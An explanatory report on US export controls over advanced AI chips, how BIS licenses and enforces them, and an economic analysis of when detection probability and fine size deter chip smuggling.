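# Detection probability, enforcement staffing and the deterrence of AI chip smuggling

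## What are the AI chip controls, and who enforces them?

Compute controls are legal limits on who may obtain or use advanced AI chips. The United States has the most far-reaching controls. It began restricting sales of these chips to China in October 2022 and has since added to the restrictions, with some reversals. Many companies comply as a matter of course. Others could profit from diversion, which means moving a controlled chip from an apparently lawful buyer to a forbidden user or country. The controls deter them only if they expect to be caught and punished. Whether they have reason to expect this depends on how the chips are shipped, who could notice a diversion, and what the authorities can then do.

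An AI chip is a processor that performs huge numbers of simple calculations at once, which is most of what training or running an AI model involves. Companies install the chips in data centres, commonly in linked servers that hold eight each. The American firm Nvidia designs the best-known AI chips, including the H200, and AMD sells a competing line. US regulators grade chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly the number of operations per second weighted by the length of the numbers involved.

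The official reason for the limits is that advanced chips could help China develop military systems that run on AI, according to *Export Controls* (2025), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's client briefing, describes a wider aim of keeping Chinese companies short of the computing power they need for frontier AI models, civilian as well as military. The chips are "dual-use" items. The same H200 can run a shopping assistant or a weapons laboratory's simulations, and most of the world may lawfully own one. Whether a sale is illegal depends on who the buyer or user is, and people can lie about that, so an inspector learns little from looking at the chip alone.

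### Which sales and rentals need a licence

An export licence is the government's permission to send a particular item to a particular recipient for a stated use. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, issues licences for dual-use goods under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Goods already abroad can need a licence to be sold from one foreign country to another (a "re-export") or handed over within a single foreign country. BIS also claims jurisdiction over certain foreign-made products of American technology or software, including chips that have never been in the United States.

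Under the longest-standing requirement, anyone sending an advanced AI chip to China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo needs a licence. Hong Kong counts as part of China. For most such chips BIS applies a "presumption of denial", which means it refuses unless the applicant can justify approval. Since November 2023 companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in those places have also needed a licence, wherever they take delivery, so a Chinese firm cannot avoid the rule by opening a subsidiary in a third country. BIS had to restate this in May 2026, as Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains, because exporters were unsure how much of the older law still applied. A year earlier the bureau had announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from the last days of the Biden administration.

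The controls have an exception for some older chips. Since 15 January 2026, BIS has reviewed applications to export the H200, its equivalents and weaker chips from the United States to China case by case. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets the conditions. The chip's TPP must be below 21,000, shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half the number sold for use in the United States, an independent American laboratory must test samples, and the recipient must screen its own customers. In November the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026) announced the release of the licence records. The committee counted nearly 900,000 chips approved in six months, according to CNA's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). Far fewer have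 reached Chinese data centres. Beijing restricts the imports, and AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia has halted the shipments and that some 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong.

BIS made the latest large change in an interim final rule that it filed on 16 November 2026 and that took effect three days later. The rule's stated purpose, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), is to stop remote arrangements in third countries from circumventing the limits on physical shipment. Before the rule, a Chinese company that could not buy a chip could usually rent one. For example, a data centre in Malaysia could let a customer in Shanghai use its Nvidia servers remotely. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access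 to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this gap to a 2009 advisory opinion, in which BIS concluded that selling computing time over a network was not an export. BIS reaffirmed that view in 2014.

The rule does this by regulating the chips rather than the rental contract. A seller needs a licence to supply advanced chips anywhere in the world if it has "knowledge" that they will go into a data centre providing more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another embargoed country. About 570 chips just under the January ceiling, or some seventy servers, would reach that threshold, which is a small installation by current standards. Linked data centres count together, so an operator cannot stay under the threshold by spreading a customer across several networked buildings. An operator that bought chips for local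 customers also needs a licence if it later turns them over to a Chinese one. Data centres already serving such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. Rentals below the threshold remain outside this particular control. The rule also contains BIS's assertions about the legal status of earlier remote-access deals, which Morrison Foerster call contestable, so how much of the past trade was lawful is still open to argument.

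The same rule extends the licence requirement for chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, none of which is under an arms embargo. According to the rule, as quoted in ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), these countries "present a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Buyers with an American headquarters or parent are exempt, though the seller must report the transaction.

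### One server, from designer to user

Suppose a company in Malaysia orders a server with eight H200-class chips. Nvidia designs the chips and pays TSMC, a contract manufacturer in Taiwan, to make them. Diverting a finished product is hardly possible at this stage, but a forbidden company could evade the controls by ordering chips of its own design through an intermediary. BIS therefore presumes that an advanced logic chip is a controlled data-centre chip unless the designer is approved or the manufacturer can rebut the presumption. The November rule left manufacturers fewer ways to rebut it.

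Next a server maker mounts the chips in a machine with memory, networking and cooling, and sells it directly or through a distributor. Whoever deals with the Malaysian customer is probably best placed to notice something wrong. A salesperson can see that the company is three months old, that its owners are hard to identify, or that it has ordered far more servers than its building could power. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the November rule requires "robust due diligence" from data centres, foundries and chip exporters, including inquiries into who owns the customer. Because the buyer is in Malaysia and has no American parent, this sale also needs a licence, so an official in Washington will read the name of the declared user before the server leaves.

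While the server is in transit, freight companies, customs officers and perhaps a bank financing the purchase each see one or two of the documents. They might notice inconsistencies between the documents, but few of them have the full set.

After the server arrives, a US official can ask to see it. BIS calls this an end-use check, a visit or inquiry to confirm that the declared user has the item and is using it as declared. A missing server is good evidence of diversion, though it may have been gone for months. A technician could also discover the diversion by accident, after receiving a repair request from a country where the server isn't supposed to be.

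The last link is the end user, who runs programs on the chips. If a customer remotely rents a server that stays in Malaysia, the chips don't move, so customs officers and visiting inspectors will find everything in order. Only the data-centre operator can readily tell who the customer is. ABC News reports that the new rule requires overseas data centres that serve companies in countries such as China, Russia and Iran to identify their end users. But the people best placed to spot a suspicious deal, whether operators or distributors, often earn money from it.

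### Whose choices matter

Organised smugglers are the clearest case, because they set out to break the rule and plan around the chance of discovery. Their methods include front companies, false statements about the end user and ownership structures that hide the real recipient, according to *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), a survey of recent enforcement by the law firm Miller & Chevalier.

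Sellers are a more mixed group. Cadence Design Systems, an American maker of chip-design software, had a Chinese customer that was an alias of the National University of Defense Technology, an institution on the Entity List, the US register of foreign parties subject to special export restrictions. BIS charged that Cadence had "reason to know" this and kept exporting to a related company after its own lawyers had spotted the warning signs. Cadence pleaded guilty in 2025 and admitted 61 violations. Applied Materials, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment, paid about $252 million in 2026 to settle allegations that it had re-exported equipment from South Korea without licences; BIS stated that the company's compliance staff had applied the wrong legal test. Neither case concerned AI chips, but they illustrate how sellers differ. A seller who ignores warning signs to make a sale may respond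 to the risk of punishment much as a smuggler does. But a company that has misread the regulations is not weighing that risk, so fear of a penalty can help only by making it check its reading more carefully beforehand.

Data-centre firms hold the chips and choose the customers. Megaspeed International, based in Singapore, rents computing power in Southeast Asian data centres to Chinese companies, a business that BIS's older opinions appeared to permit. The company is separately suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, but this allegation is unproven.

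A company in China that acquires a smuggled server may break American law, but Chinese police will not arrest anyone for it. Beijing has its own limits on H200 imports, but they are meant to reduce reliance on American technology and do not help US investigators. Because the final buyer has so little to fear, deterrence has to work mostly on people earlier in the chain who have an American business, a bank account that US authorities can reach, or a wish to travel.

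### Deterring, intercepting and punishing

Enforcement can deter a violation, as when a distributor turns down a tempting offer. It can also intercept one, as when officials refuse a licence or stop a shipment at the port, or punish the violator afterwards. Enforcement can achieve one of these without the others. Seizing a shipment keeps the chips from prohibited users even if officials never find out who sent it. A conviction two years after delivery comes too late to stop the chips from being used to train models in the meantime, so its main value is in deterring others.

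That effect depends on two probabilities. The detection probability is the chance that the authorities learn of a given violation. The sanction probability is the chance that they detect the violation, prove it and punish it. Suppose smugglers divert 100 shipments in a year, BIS hears of 20, and 5 of those cases end in a penalty. The detection probability is then 20% and the sanction probability, which also counts the undetected shipments, is 5%. The sanction probability cannot exceed the detection probability, and it may be much lower, since a suspect may live beyond the reach of American courts or the evidence may not show what a seller knew. People considering a violation know neither probability, so they act on their own guesses.

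General deterrence is the effect of enforcement on people whom nobody has inspected or punished. For example, a reseller might drop a questionable customer after reading about a competitor's conviction. Specific deterrence is the effect on the later conduct of those who were inspected or punished, such as a distributor who pays a fine and then checks every new buyer's ownership. An agency that can visit only a few sites relies heavily on general deterrence, because specific deterrence affects only the sites it visits.

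### Who does the enforcing

Licensing officers at BIS judge applications before anything ships. They screen the parties against internal watch lists and pass the application to the Departments of Defense, Energy and State, which each make a recommendation. Disagreements go up through a formal dispute process, and BIS records the result. GAO auditors found that the other departments lacked ready access to all the relevant information, which sat in several systems, and that BIS had sometimes removed agreed licence conditions without consulting them. BIS replied that those conditions were redundant or inconsistent with its standard terms. A larger limitation is that licensing officers see only the people who apply, so a smuggler who ships without a licence never enters their files. They do have a chance to catch a smuggler who applies under a false name.

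Export control officers are BIS officials posted abroad, and their main work is end-use checks. They may visit a buyer before BIS decides on a licence, to check that the company is what it claims to be, or after delivery, to check that the goods are there. Because they are working in a foreign country, they cannot search a warehouse or arrest its owner. But a bad result can lead BIS to put the company on a restricted list, which also cuts it off from some lawful American supplies.

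Special agents are BIS's criminal investigators, usually based in the United States, where they have police powers. They investigate suspected violations and gather evidence. BIS can then impose an administrative penalty, typically a fine, on its own authority. A criminal conviction requires prosecutors at the Department of Justice, who decide independently whether to bring a case and must meet a higher standard of proof. Cadence faced both kinds of action at once. In June 2026 BIS imposed a civil penalty of about $36 million on Robert Bosch, the German engineering group, over sensors and software for the Chinese company Huawei. Miller & Chevalier report that prosecutors declined to bring charges because Bosch had disclosed the violations itself, cooperated and corrected the problems.

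## When does the risk of being caught outweigh the profit?

A distributor who could make a forbidden sale has to weigh a likely profit against an uncertain punishment. The usual starting point for analysing that choice is Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974), an article that first appeared in 1968. Gary Becker, an economist at the University of Chicago, did without special theories of the criminal character. In the article a person commits an offence if its expected utility exceeds what the same time and money would bring elsewhere. Expected utility is the satisfaction from each possible outcome, multiplied by that outcome's probability and added up. For a single offence it is

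EU = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

Here p is the probability of conviction, Y is the offender's income from the offence and f is the punishment expressed in money. The utility function U converts an amount of money into the satisfaction it brings the offender. The first term applies if the offender is convicted, and the second if not. For a prison sentence, f includes the prisoner's lost earnings and the value of the lost freedom, so the same sentence costs a well-paid executive more than a courier.

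Raising either p or f lowers the expected utility of offending. Becker adds up everyone's choices into a supply of offences, O(p, f, u), where u stands for all other influences, such as the pay from lawful work.

The arithmetic is simplest for someone who is risk-neutral, who cares only about the average result in money. Their expected profit is Y − pf, where pf is the expected penalty, or the probability of punishment multiplied by its size. A violation stops being profitable on average when p reaches Y ÷ f, the break-even probability.

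For smuggling it's easier to count what the smuggler has gained or lost once everything is over. Let p be the sanction probability, G the profit if nobody punishes the deal, and L the net loss if somebody does. The average result is (1 − p) × G − p × L. Setting this to zero and solving for p gives

break-even p = G ÷ (G + L)

If a smuggling deal would earn $1 million when it goes unpunished and lose $3 million when it is punished, it breaks even at a 25% probability of punishment, or 1 ÷ (1 + 3). At any lower probability, the deal is profitable on average.

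### Tax evasion and the scale of the fine

Michael Allingham and Agnar Sandmo adapted this reasoning to taxes in *Income Tax Evasion* (1972). The economist Rablen considers the tax model little more than a specific application of Becker's, but it usefully allows the taxpayer to choose how much to hide as well as whether to hide anything.

A taxpayer has a true income W, which the tax office doesn't know, and declares an amount X. The tax rate on declared income is θ. With probability p the office audits the return and finds everything, and the taxpayer then pays a higher rate, π, on the undeclared part. The expected utility is

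EU = (1 − p) × U(W − θX) + p × U(W − θX − π(W − X))

Hiding one dollar of income saves θ, the tax rate, and adds an expected penalty of pπ, where p is the probability of an audit and π is the penalty rate. Some evasion is worthwhile if pπ is less than θ, so the break-even audit probability is θ ÷ π. If the penalty is 60 cents per hidden dollar, the break-even probability is 50% at a 30% tax rate and 67% at a 40% tax rate. Raising the tax therefore makes evasion more tempting, but it also makes taxpayers poorer, which may make them more cautious. Allingham and Sandmo could not say which effect is larger.

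Shlomo Yitzhaki's *A Note on Income Tax Evasion* (1974) points out that many countries set the fine as a multiple of the evaded tax, not of the hidden income. If the multiple is s, then π = sθ, and the break-even probability becomes θ ÷ sθ, or 1 ÷ s, because the tax rate cancels out. An evader who must pay twice the evaded tax faces a break-even probability of 50% whether the tax rate is 20% or 60%. A higher rate raises the stake and the fine together, so its only remaining effect is to make the evader poorer and therefore more cautious, and evasion should fall. Most empirical work has found the opposite, so the model's predictions should not be taken too literally. The arithmetic of scaling the fine to the evaded tax still holds, and it matters for chips.

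Both models also treat p as a fixed number. *Catch Laffer If You Can* (Distefano and Reito, 2025) lets p depend on how hard the evader works to conceal and how hard the authority works to detect. The same must be true of smuggling, where a large profit can pay for better concealment.

### A $50 million deal

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), an estimate of chip smuggling by a research group that studies trends in AI, includes in its table of reported deals one for about 2,000 chips, with a manufacturer's price of roughly $50 million and a resale price of $103 million. The higher figure comes from Swanson and Fu's *With smugglers and front companies, China is skirting US AI bans* (New York Times, August 2024), in which a businessman in Shenzhen showed the reporters photographs and a message arranging a delivery for that sum. The message was with his supplier, so the $103 million might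 be what he paid, and he did not state his profit. The $50 million is what such equipment normally costs. This example therefore uses the reported prices but assumes the profit, with a smuggler buying for $50 million, selling for $103 million and gaining $53 million before other costs.

The maximum civil penalty, set in January 2025, is $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, according to BIS's *Penalties*. BIS sometimes imposes the maximum. Gerut (2026) reports in *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* that Applied Materials paid $252 million, exactly twice the $126 million value of its shipments. Here, a fine of twice the purchase price would be $100 million.

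How likely punishment must be depends on what else the smuggler loses. The table gives all amounts in millions of dollars.

| What punishment involves | Net loss (L) | Break-even, fine of twice the purchase price | Break-even, fine of twice the resale price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggler pays the fine but keeps the gain | 100 − 53 = 47 | 53 ÷ (53 + 47) = 53% | 53 ÷ (53 + 153) = 26% |
| Smuggler pays the fine and forfeits the gain | 100 | 53 ÷ (53 + 100) = 35% | 53 ÷ (53 + 206) = 20% |
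| Officials seize the goods unsold and the smuggler pays the fine | 50 + 100 = 150 | 53 ÷ (53 + 150) = 26% | 53 ÷ (53 + 256) = 17% |
| Smuggler forfeits the gain but pays only 10 of the fine | 10 | 53 ÷ (53 + 10) = 84% | 84% |

In the first row, the smuggler keeps the $53 million gain and pays a $100 million fine, for a net loss of $47 million. Forfeiting the gain raises the loss to $100 million. If officials seize the servers before the sale, the smuggler makes no gain and loses the $50 million purchase price on top of the fine. In the last row, the government can collect only $10 million of the $100 million fine because the rest of the smuggler's money is out of reach. The smuggler bases the decision on that $10 million, and smuggling is profitable unless punishment is very likely.

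Basing the fine on the resale price roughly doubles it, to about $206 million. This considerably lowers the figures in the first three rows but doesn't change the fourth, because the government still collects $10 million there.

These are the probabilities of being penalized. If half of detected violations end in a penalty, the authorities must detect about 70% of deals to reach the 35% in the second row.

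The gain in this example is relatively high. Digitimes reported in mid-2025 that racks of Nvidia's B200 chips were selling in China at about 50% above the standard price, and the price in another deal in Epoch AI's table rose from $180 million to $230 million, a 28% markup. If the smuggler forfeits the gain and pays twice the purchase price, the break-even probability is 20% for a 50% markup and 12% for a 28% markup. The size of the deal doesn't affect this probability, because the gain and the fine both grow in proportion to it.

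Yitzhaki's point about scaling applies here, because a fine based on the purchase price doesn't rise with the markup. If tighter controls make chips scarcer in China and push up the resale price, smuggling becomes harder to deter. Anything that lowers the black-market price, including lawful sales, reduces how much enforcement the controls need. If the fine were instead twice the gain, on top of forfeiture, the break-even probability would be 1/3 at every markup.

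The table omits broker fees and freight, which reduce the smuggler's gain. It also omits the profit the smuggler could have made from lawful trade, which we must subtract because Becker compares crime with other uses of time and money. If the same $50 million could have earned $5 million lawfully, the 35% figure falls to 31%.

Violators can also face criminal penalties of up to 20 years in prison and $1 million per violation, and BIS can bar them from taking part in American exports. Suppose a distributor has a lawful business worth $200 million that depends on American goods. If it lost that business as well as the gain and the $100 million fine, its net loss would be $300 million, and the break-even probability would be 53 ÷ 353, or 15%. A shell company set up for one transaction has no such business to lose. For the person in the last row of the table, prison may be the only punishment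 that matters. If that person would pay $50 million to avoid a likely sentence, the break-even probability drops from 84% to 47%, provided that American authorities can make an arrest.

### Repeated shipments

Smugglers who succeed once tend to have reasons to try again. If each shipment carries an independent 5% risk of punishment, the chance of being punished at least once over twenty shipments is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%.

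If punishment covers only the shipment that the authorities catch, a smuggler who runs twenty shipments would still profit on average, despite the 64% chance of being caught at least once. The 35% break-even figure applies to the risk on a single shipment, which is only 5% here. Each shipment earns $53 million with 95% probability and loses $100 million with 5% probability, for an average profit of about $45 million, or about $900 million over all twenty.

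Repeated smuggling can become unprofitable if one arrest exposes the earlier deals. Epoch AI argues that catching a repeat offender reveals previous transactions, since investigators can go through old messages, invoices and bank records. Suppose that the smuggler then forfeits every past gain and pays $100 million for each shipment, including the last. Someone who planned to stop after twenty shipments would have a 36% chance of keeping $1.06 billion. The expected loss from arrest would be about $566 million, which is the sum of the losses from an arrest at each of the twenty shipments, weighted by their probabilities. The plan would lose about $186 million on average, even though a single shipment at the same 5% risk is very profitable.

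A smuggler who understood this might still smuggle, but would stop early. After six undetected shipments they would hold $318 million, and a seventh would put all of it at risk for another $53 million. On these numbers, the seventh shipment is a very slightly losing bet. The threat of having past deals exposed therefore works mainly against long-running operations, which also move the most chips. It works less well if the smuggler has moved the money somewhere safe, because the government then can't collect the additional fines.

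The assumption that the risk of detection is independent across shipments is doubtful. A supplier who grows suspicious may check every later order more closely, making the twentieth shipment riskier than the first. But a smuggler with a cooperative supplier may face very little risk on any shipment until someone outside the arrangement notices.

### Late punishment and attitudes to risk

Smugglers profit within weeks but may not be punished for years. In October 2026 a contractor linked to the server maker Super Micro Computer pleaded guilty to conspiring to violate the export controls (China Economic Review, *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China*, 2026). Prosecutors had filed charges in March 2026 over a scheme that, according to the indictment, began around October 2023. They accuse the contractor and two others of conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion worth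 of technology. One of the others, a co-founder of the company, has pleaded not guilty. David Rybicki, a defence lawyer, told Gerut that most such investigations take years to develop.

To someone who can earn 10% a year on their money, a payment due in three years costs only 75% of its face value, because 1 ÷ 1.1³ is 0.75. If a smuggler gains now but faces the forfeiture and fine three years later, the break-even probability in the second row of the table rises from 35% to 46%. With a 20% annual return, it would rise to 60%. Delay also gives a smuggler time to spend or hide the money.

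Few people are exactly risk-neutral. A risk-averse person values a gamble at less than its average result. Suppose a smuggler has $150 million and their satisfaction rises with the logarithm of their wealth, a common assumption that means each extra million matters less. The deal that forfeits the gain would leave them with either $203 million or $50 million. It stops being worthwhile to them at a 22% risk of being caught, instead of 35%, because the large loss counts for more. Someone who enjoys risk would tolerate more than 35%.

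Attitudes to risk also affect whether the probability or the severity of punishment deters more. A 10% chance of losing $100 million and a 20% chance of losing $50 million carry the same expected penalty, but Becker shows that a risk-averse offender fears the first more and a risk-lover fears the second more. He also cites studies of seven American felonies in which the probability of conviction usually had a larger effect than the severity of the punishment, and infers that these offenders liked risk. Impatience or a lack of assets could produce the same pattern in offenders who don't like risk. The last years of a long sentence hardly deter people who care little about the distant future, and the last millions of a large fine don't deter people who have too few assets to pay them.

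### What smugglers believe about the risk

Smugglers can only guess at the sanction probability, p, so they decide based on their own estimate. A distributor who believes p is 40% will turn down the $50 million deal even if the real figure is 5%, so the controls will have worked. If the distributor believes p is 5%, the deal will go ahead even if the real figure is 40%. A better detection system that is unknown outside the government can intercept shipments, but it won't deter smugglers until its results become visible.

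Messages that Gerut quotes from an American criminal case suggest how one alleged smuggler judged the risk of being caught. Prosecutors allege that three people conspired to send Nvidia chips to China. One of them allegedly told another to delete every mention of China from a sales pitch, since it would "draw attention from US government". When the other replied that people outside the group had already seen the details, the first allegedly answered that "no one can hold it as evidence against us". If the messages are genuine, their writer took detection seriously but thought proof was unlikely. Advertising inspections would do little to deter this person, but news of convictions based on chat messages might do more.

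Most of the research on how people form these beliefs concerns street crime. For *Individual Perceptions of the Criminal Justice System* (2007), Lance Lochner used repeated surveys of the same young American men. Those who committed crimes without being arrested lowered their estimates of the risk, while those who were arrested raised theirs. A sibling's experience had a similar effect. Shamena Anwar and Thomas Loughran studied serious juvenile offenders in *Testing a Bayesian Learning Theory of Deterrence among Serious Juvenile Offenders* (2011). After committing one crime, an offender who was arrested for it estimated the risk to be about 6% higher than one who escaped arrest. More experienced offenders changed their estimates less.

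To see why experience has this effect, suppose a newcomer to smuggling estimates a 20% risk of punishment, about as firmly as if they had watched ten deals and seen the authorities punish two. After ten unpunished shipments of their own, the tally is two in twenty, and the estimate falls to 10%. If the authorities had instead punished the first shipment, the tally would be three in eleven, or 27%. When enforcement is thin, most shipments go unpunished, so active smugglers gradually learn how thin it is. People who have never smuggled don't get this evidence and may keep overestimating the risk. A reputation for strict enforcement therefore probably deters ordinary distributors more than established smugglers.

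The public seems to know little about how much punishment is actually imposed. For *The Missing Link in General Deterrence Research* (2005), Gary Kleck and colleagues interviewed 1,500 residents of 54 large urban US counties and found essentially no relation between actual levels of punishment in a county and what its residents believed about them. Chip distributors may be better informed, because they employ export lawyers and read the trade press, but a survey would be worth doing because nobody appears to have asked them.

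News of an arrest can also have mixed effects. In October 2026, federal agents arrested the owner of a California technology company on charges that no court has yet tested (Department of Justice, *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer*, 2026). Someone in the trade might conclude that smugglers go to prison, but might also notice that one person could allegedly ship more than $300 million worth of servers before being arrested.

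Near misses are also ambiguous. The Wire China describes a buyer who falsely named a company in Thailand as the end user of a $55.6 million order for Nvidia equipment. BIS agents detained the first shipment in February 2025, but the buyer, "undeterred", changed strategy and carried on. A detention shows that the authorities are watching, but it may also suggest that a smuggler who is discovered loses only one shipment. If seizure is the only consequence, the net loss in the $50 million example is just the purchase price, and the break-even probability is 53 ÷ 103, or 51%. A smuggler who saw the risk that way could reasonably try again after losing a shipment.

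### Do offenders calculate?

Becker's approach requires only that some people respond when the risk of being caught changes. Many people object that criminals act on impulse or never consider getting caught, and that hardly any of them could state the probability of being punished. Becker anticipated part of this objection, writing that the approach does not assume "perfect knowledge, lightning-fast calculation".

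Suppose 100 distributors receive a tempting offer. Seventy would refuse at any price, and twenty would accept whatever the risk. The other ten would accept but could be deterred. If five of them back out after a well-publicised conviction, violations fall from thirty to twenty-five. The seventy and the twenty make no calculation, and the five may back out only because they feel uneasy about the customer. Becker notes that nearly all theories of crime accept that a higher probability of conviction reduces offending, "perhaps substantially, perhaps negligibly". They disagree about the size of the reduction, which a formula can't settle.

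Large-scale chip smuggling also involves more calculation than most crime, because it requires purchase orders, financing and weeks of negotiation. In the case Gerut describes, the accused allegedly used a group chat to track the chips' market value in China, and one of them allegedly wrote that business was "lucrative". People who follow a resale price so closely can presumably estimate the risk too, though perhaps poorly.

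The objection is stronger against the exact percentages. Smugglers differ in their costs, wealth and tolerance for risk, so if the break-even probability is 35%, some may still smuggle at 36% and others may be deterred at 34%. For income tax, the model predicts that at realistic audit rates and fines far more people would evade than actually do, which suggests that conscience, habit or an exaggerated fear of audits restrains many of them. Some of these restraints must also affect chip distributors. They are less likely to affect organised smugglers, who have already decided to break the law, so the break-even figures are probably a closer guide to their behaviour.

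## Can heavier penalties make up for rare detection?

A government with few investigators could deter violations by harshly punishing the few it finds. Becker gave this idea its standard form. For a risk-neutral offender, halving the probability of punishment and doubling the fine leaves deterrence unchanged. The government saves money, because a lower probability requires fewer investigators, lawyers and courts. The larger fine costs society almost nothing, since it only moves money from the offender to the treasury. Becker concluded that with risk-neutral offenders the cheapest policy is to push the probability close to zero and raise the fine until it deters as much as the government wants.

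Suppose smugglers are considering 100 deals a year, each with the $53 million gain from the earlier example. Suppose also that detecting and proving one deal costs the government $2 million (an invented figure). If the government punishes half the deals, it spends $100 million, and the deals stop being profitable once it takes back the gain and adds a $53 million fine. If it punishes only 5%, it spends $10 million, but the fine has to be about $1 billion. In theory, the two policies deter equally well and the second is $90 million cheaper.

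Hardly any government goes far in using heavier penalties to make up for rare detection. If the two were interchangeable, a city could replace a $50 parking fine that catches one driver in ten with a $50,000 fine that catches one in ten thousand. Economists have since shown that the argument assumes offenders can pay, the law can reach them, courts convict as readily when the punishment is severe, and minor offences are still punished less severely than grave ones.

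### How large a fine the law allows

The maximum civil fine for an export violation is $374,474 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. The flat amount normally rises with inflation every January, but it did not in 2026 because a government shutdown had kept the Bureau of Labor Statistics from producing the October 2025 price index, on which the law bases the adjustment. *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026* (Vought, 2026), a memo from the White House budget director, therefore told agencies to keep the 2025 amounts. *US Inflation Adjustment for Federal Civil Monetary Penalties Nixed for 2026*, by the law firm Baker McKenzie, lists export-control penalties among those affected. *Adjustments for inflation to civil monetary penalties*, in the online edition of federal regulations (eCFR), still gave the old figure in August.

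The missed adjustment hardly matters for chips, because twice the transaction's value exceeds the flat amount once the transaction is worth more than about $187,000. A single eight-chip server costs $200,000 at $25,000 a chip, the average price in the $50 million deal.

A smuggler who keeps the gain even when sanctioned loses money on average only if the fine exceeds the gain divided by the sanction probability. At a 25% sanction probability, the fine for a $53 million gain must exceed $212 million, which is more than four times the purchase price. The law allows a fine of up to twice the purchase price. The table shows the break-even fine in millions of dollars.

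| Sanction probability | Smuggler keeps the gain | Smuggler forfeits the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 106 | 53 |
| 25% | 212 | 159 |
| 10% | 530 | 477 |
| 5% | 1,060 | 1,007 |
| 1% | 5,300 | 5,247 |

With a maximum fine of $100 million, only the fine in the top right cell is allowed. Forfeiture helps a lot when punishment is likely but hardly at all when punishment is rare, because nearly all the deterrence must then come from the fine.

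The ceiling applies to each violation, so BIS could in principle exceed twice the purchase price by charging a false statement as well as the unlicensed export. It has more room to do this in small cases. KPMG's *U.S. BIS reaches settlement with manufacturer for export control violations* (2026) describes a Californian company that sold about $400,000 worth of brushes to two Chinese companies on the Entity List. BIS counted 18 violations, which allowed it to set a penalty of $1.7 million, more than four times the sales, although it suspended payment. Criminal courts can also exceed the export statute's limit of $1 million per violation, because a general federal sentencing law lets judges fine an offender twice the gross gain. Combined with forfeiture, such a fine gives a break-even probability of one third.

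The current maximum fine is more than enough to deter an established distributor that earns normal profits and has the assets to pay. If the distributor earns a 5% margin on a $50 million sale, it gains $2.5 million and risks a $100 million fine, so the sale stops being worthwhile once the chance of being fined reaches 2.5%. However, the maximum is too low for people who earn smuggling profits.

The person who decides to make a sale may not be the one who pays the penalty. A salesperson earns commission on a suspicious order, while the shareholders bear the fine. In *Should Employees Be Subject to Fines and Imprisonment Given the Existence of Corporate Liability?* (1993), the economists Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell argue that punishing individuals as well as the company can be worthwhile, because the worst a company can usually do to its staff is dismiss them.

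### Offenders who cannot pay or are out of reach

*A Note on Optimal Fines When Wealth Varies Among Individuals* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1991) models a case in which some offenders are too poor to pay the fine that Becker's argument requires. Raising the fine has no effect on these people, so the government can deter them only by catching more of them. But rich offenders would then be caught more often too, and if the fine stayed at its maximum, it would deter them from acts that benefit society on balance. The best fine is therefore usually lower than the wealth of the richest offenders, and it may be lower than the wealth of most.

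Excessive deterrence in the chip trade could lead a server maker to refuse every customer in Malaysia, including honest ones, because one mistake might ruin it. The model assumes a single fine, but BIS can reduce this danger by adjusting the fine to the offender's conduct. It has no comparable way to collect a large fine from a front company with few assets. Suppose American authorities can collect only $10 million from a smuggler, on top of the forfeited gain. At a 25% probability of sanction, that would deter smuggling for gains of up to $3.3 million. Doubling the legal maximum fine would not change this figure, whereas doubling the probability would raise it to $10 million.

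Distance has a similar effect. If BIS learns of 20% of deals, but only a quarter of the people responsible have assets or a presence where American authorities can act, the sanction probability is at most 5%. By Becker's reasoning, the government should then fine those it can reach about $1 billion each. The fine would not deter the others, who can choose to do business where they are out of reach. A heavier fine could even shift smuggling from people with something to lose in the United States to people without, which would raise the average profit of those who remain.

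### Reluctant courts and equal punishments

A harsher law may also produce fewer convictions. *Reasonable Doubt and the Optimal Magnitude of Fines* (James Andreoni, 1991) models jurors who demand stronger evidence when the sentence is severe, because they are more reluctant to risk convicting an innocent person. In eighteenth-century England, theft of goods worth 40 shillings from a house carried the death penalty, and juries often valued the stolen goods at 39 shillings to avoid it, a practice the jurist William Blackstone called "pious perjury".

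Raising a penalty can make an offence more attractive if it leads to fewer convictions. In the $53 million deal with forfeiture, a $100 million fine and a 20% sanction probability, the smuggler's average profit is $22.4 million. If doubling the fine cuts the sanction probability to 10%, the expected fine is still $20 million, but the smuggler keeps the gain more often, so the average profit rises to $27.7 million.

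It is uncertain how much this matters for the chip controls. BIS can impose a civil fine without a jury, so the effect should be stronger in criminal cases, where the prosecution often has to show what a seller knew. But a company that would settle a civil case for $5 million may spend years contesting a $100 million fine, leaving the officials handling its case less time for others.

George Stigler raised a different problem in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (1970). Stigler noted that if a thief loses a hand for taking five dollars, the thief might as well take five thousand. Punishments have to rise with the harm so that people who will offend anyway have a reason to do less harm, an effect he called marginal deterrence. A government that follows Becker's advice and sets every fine at the offender's entire wealth loses this effect.

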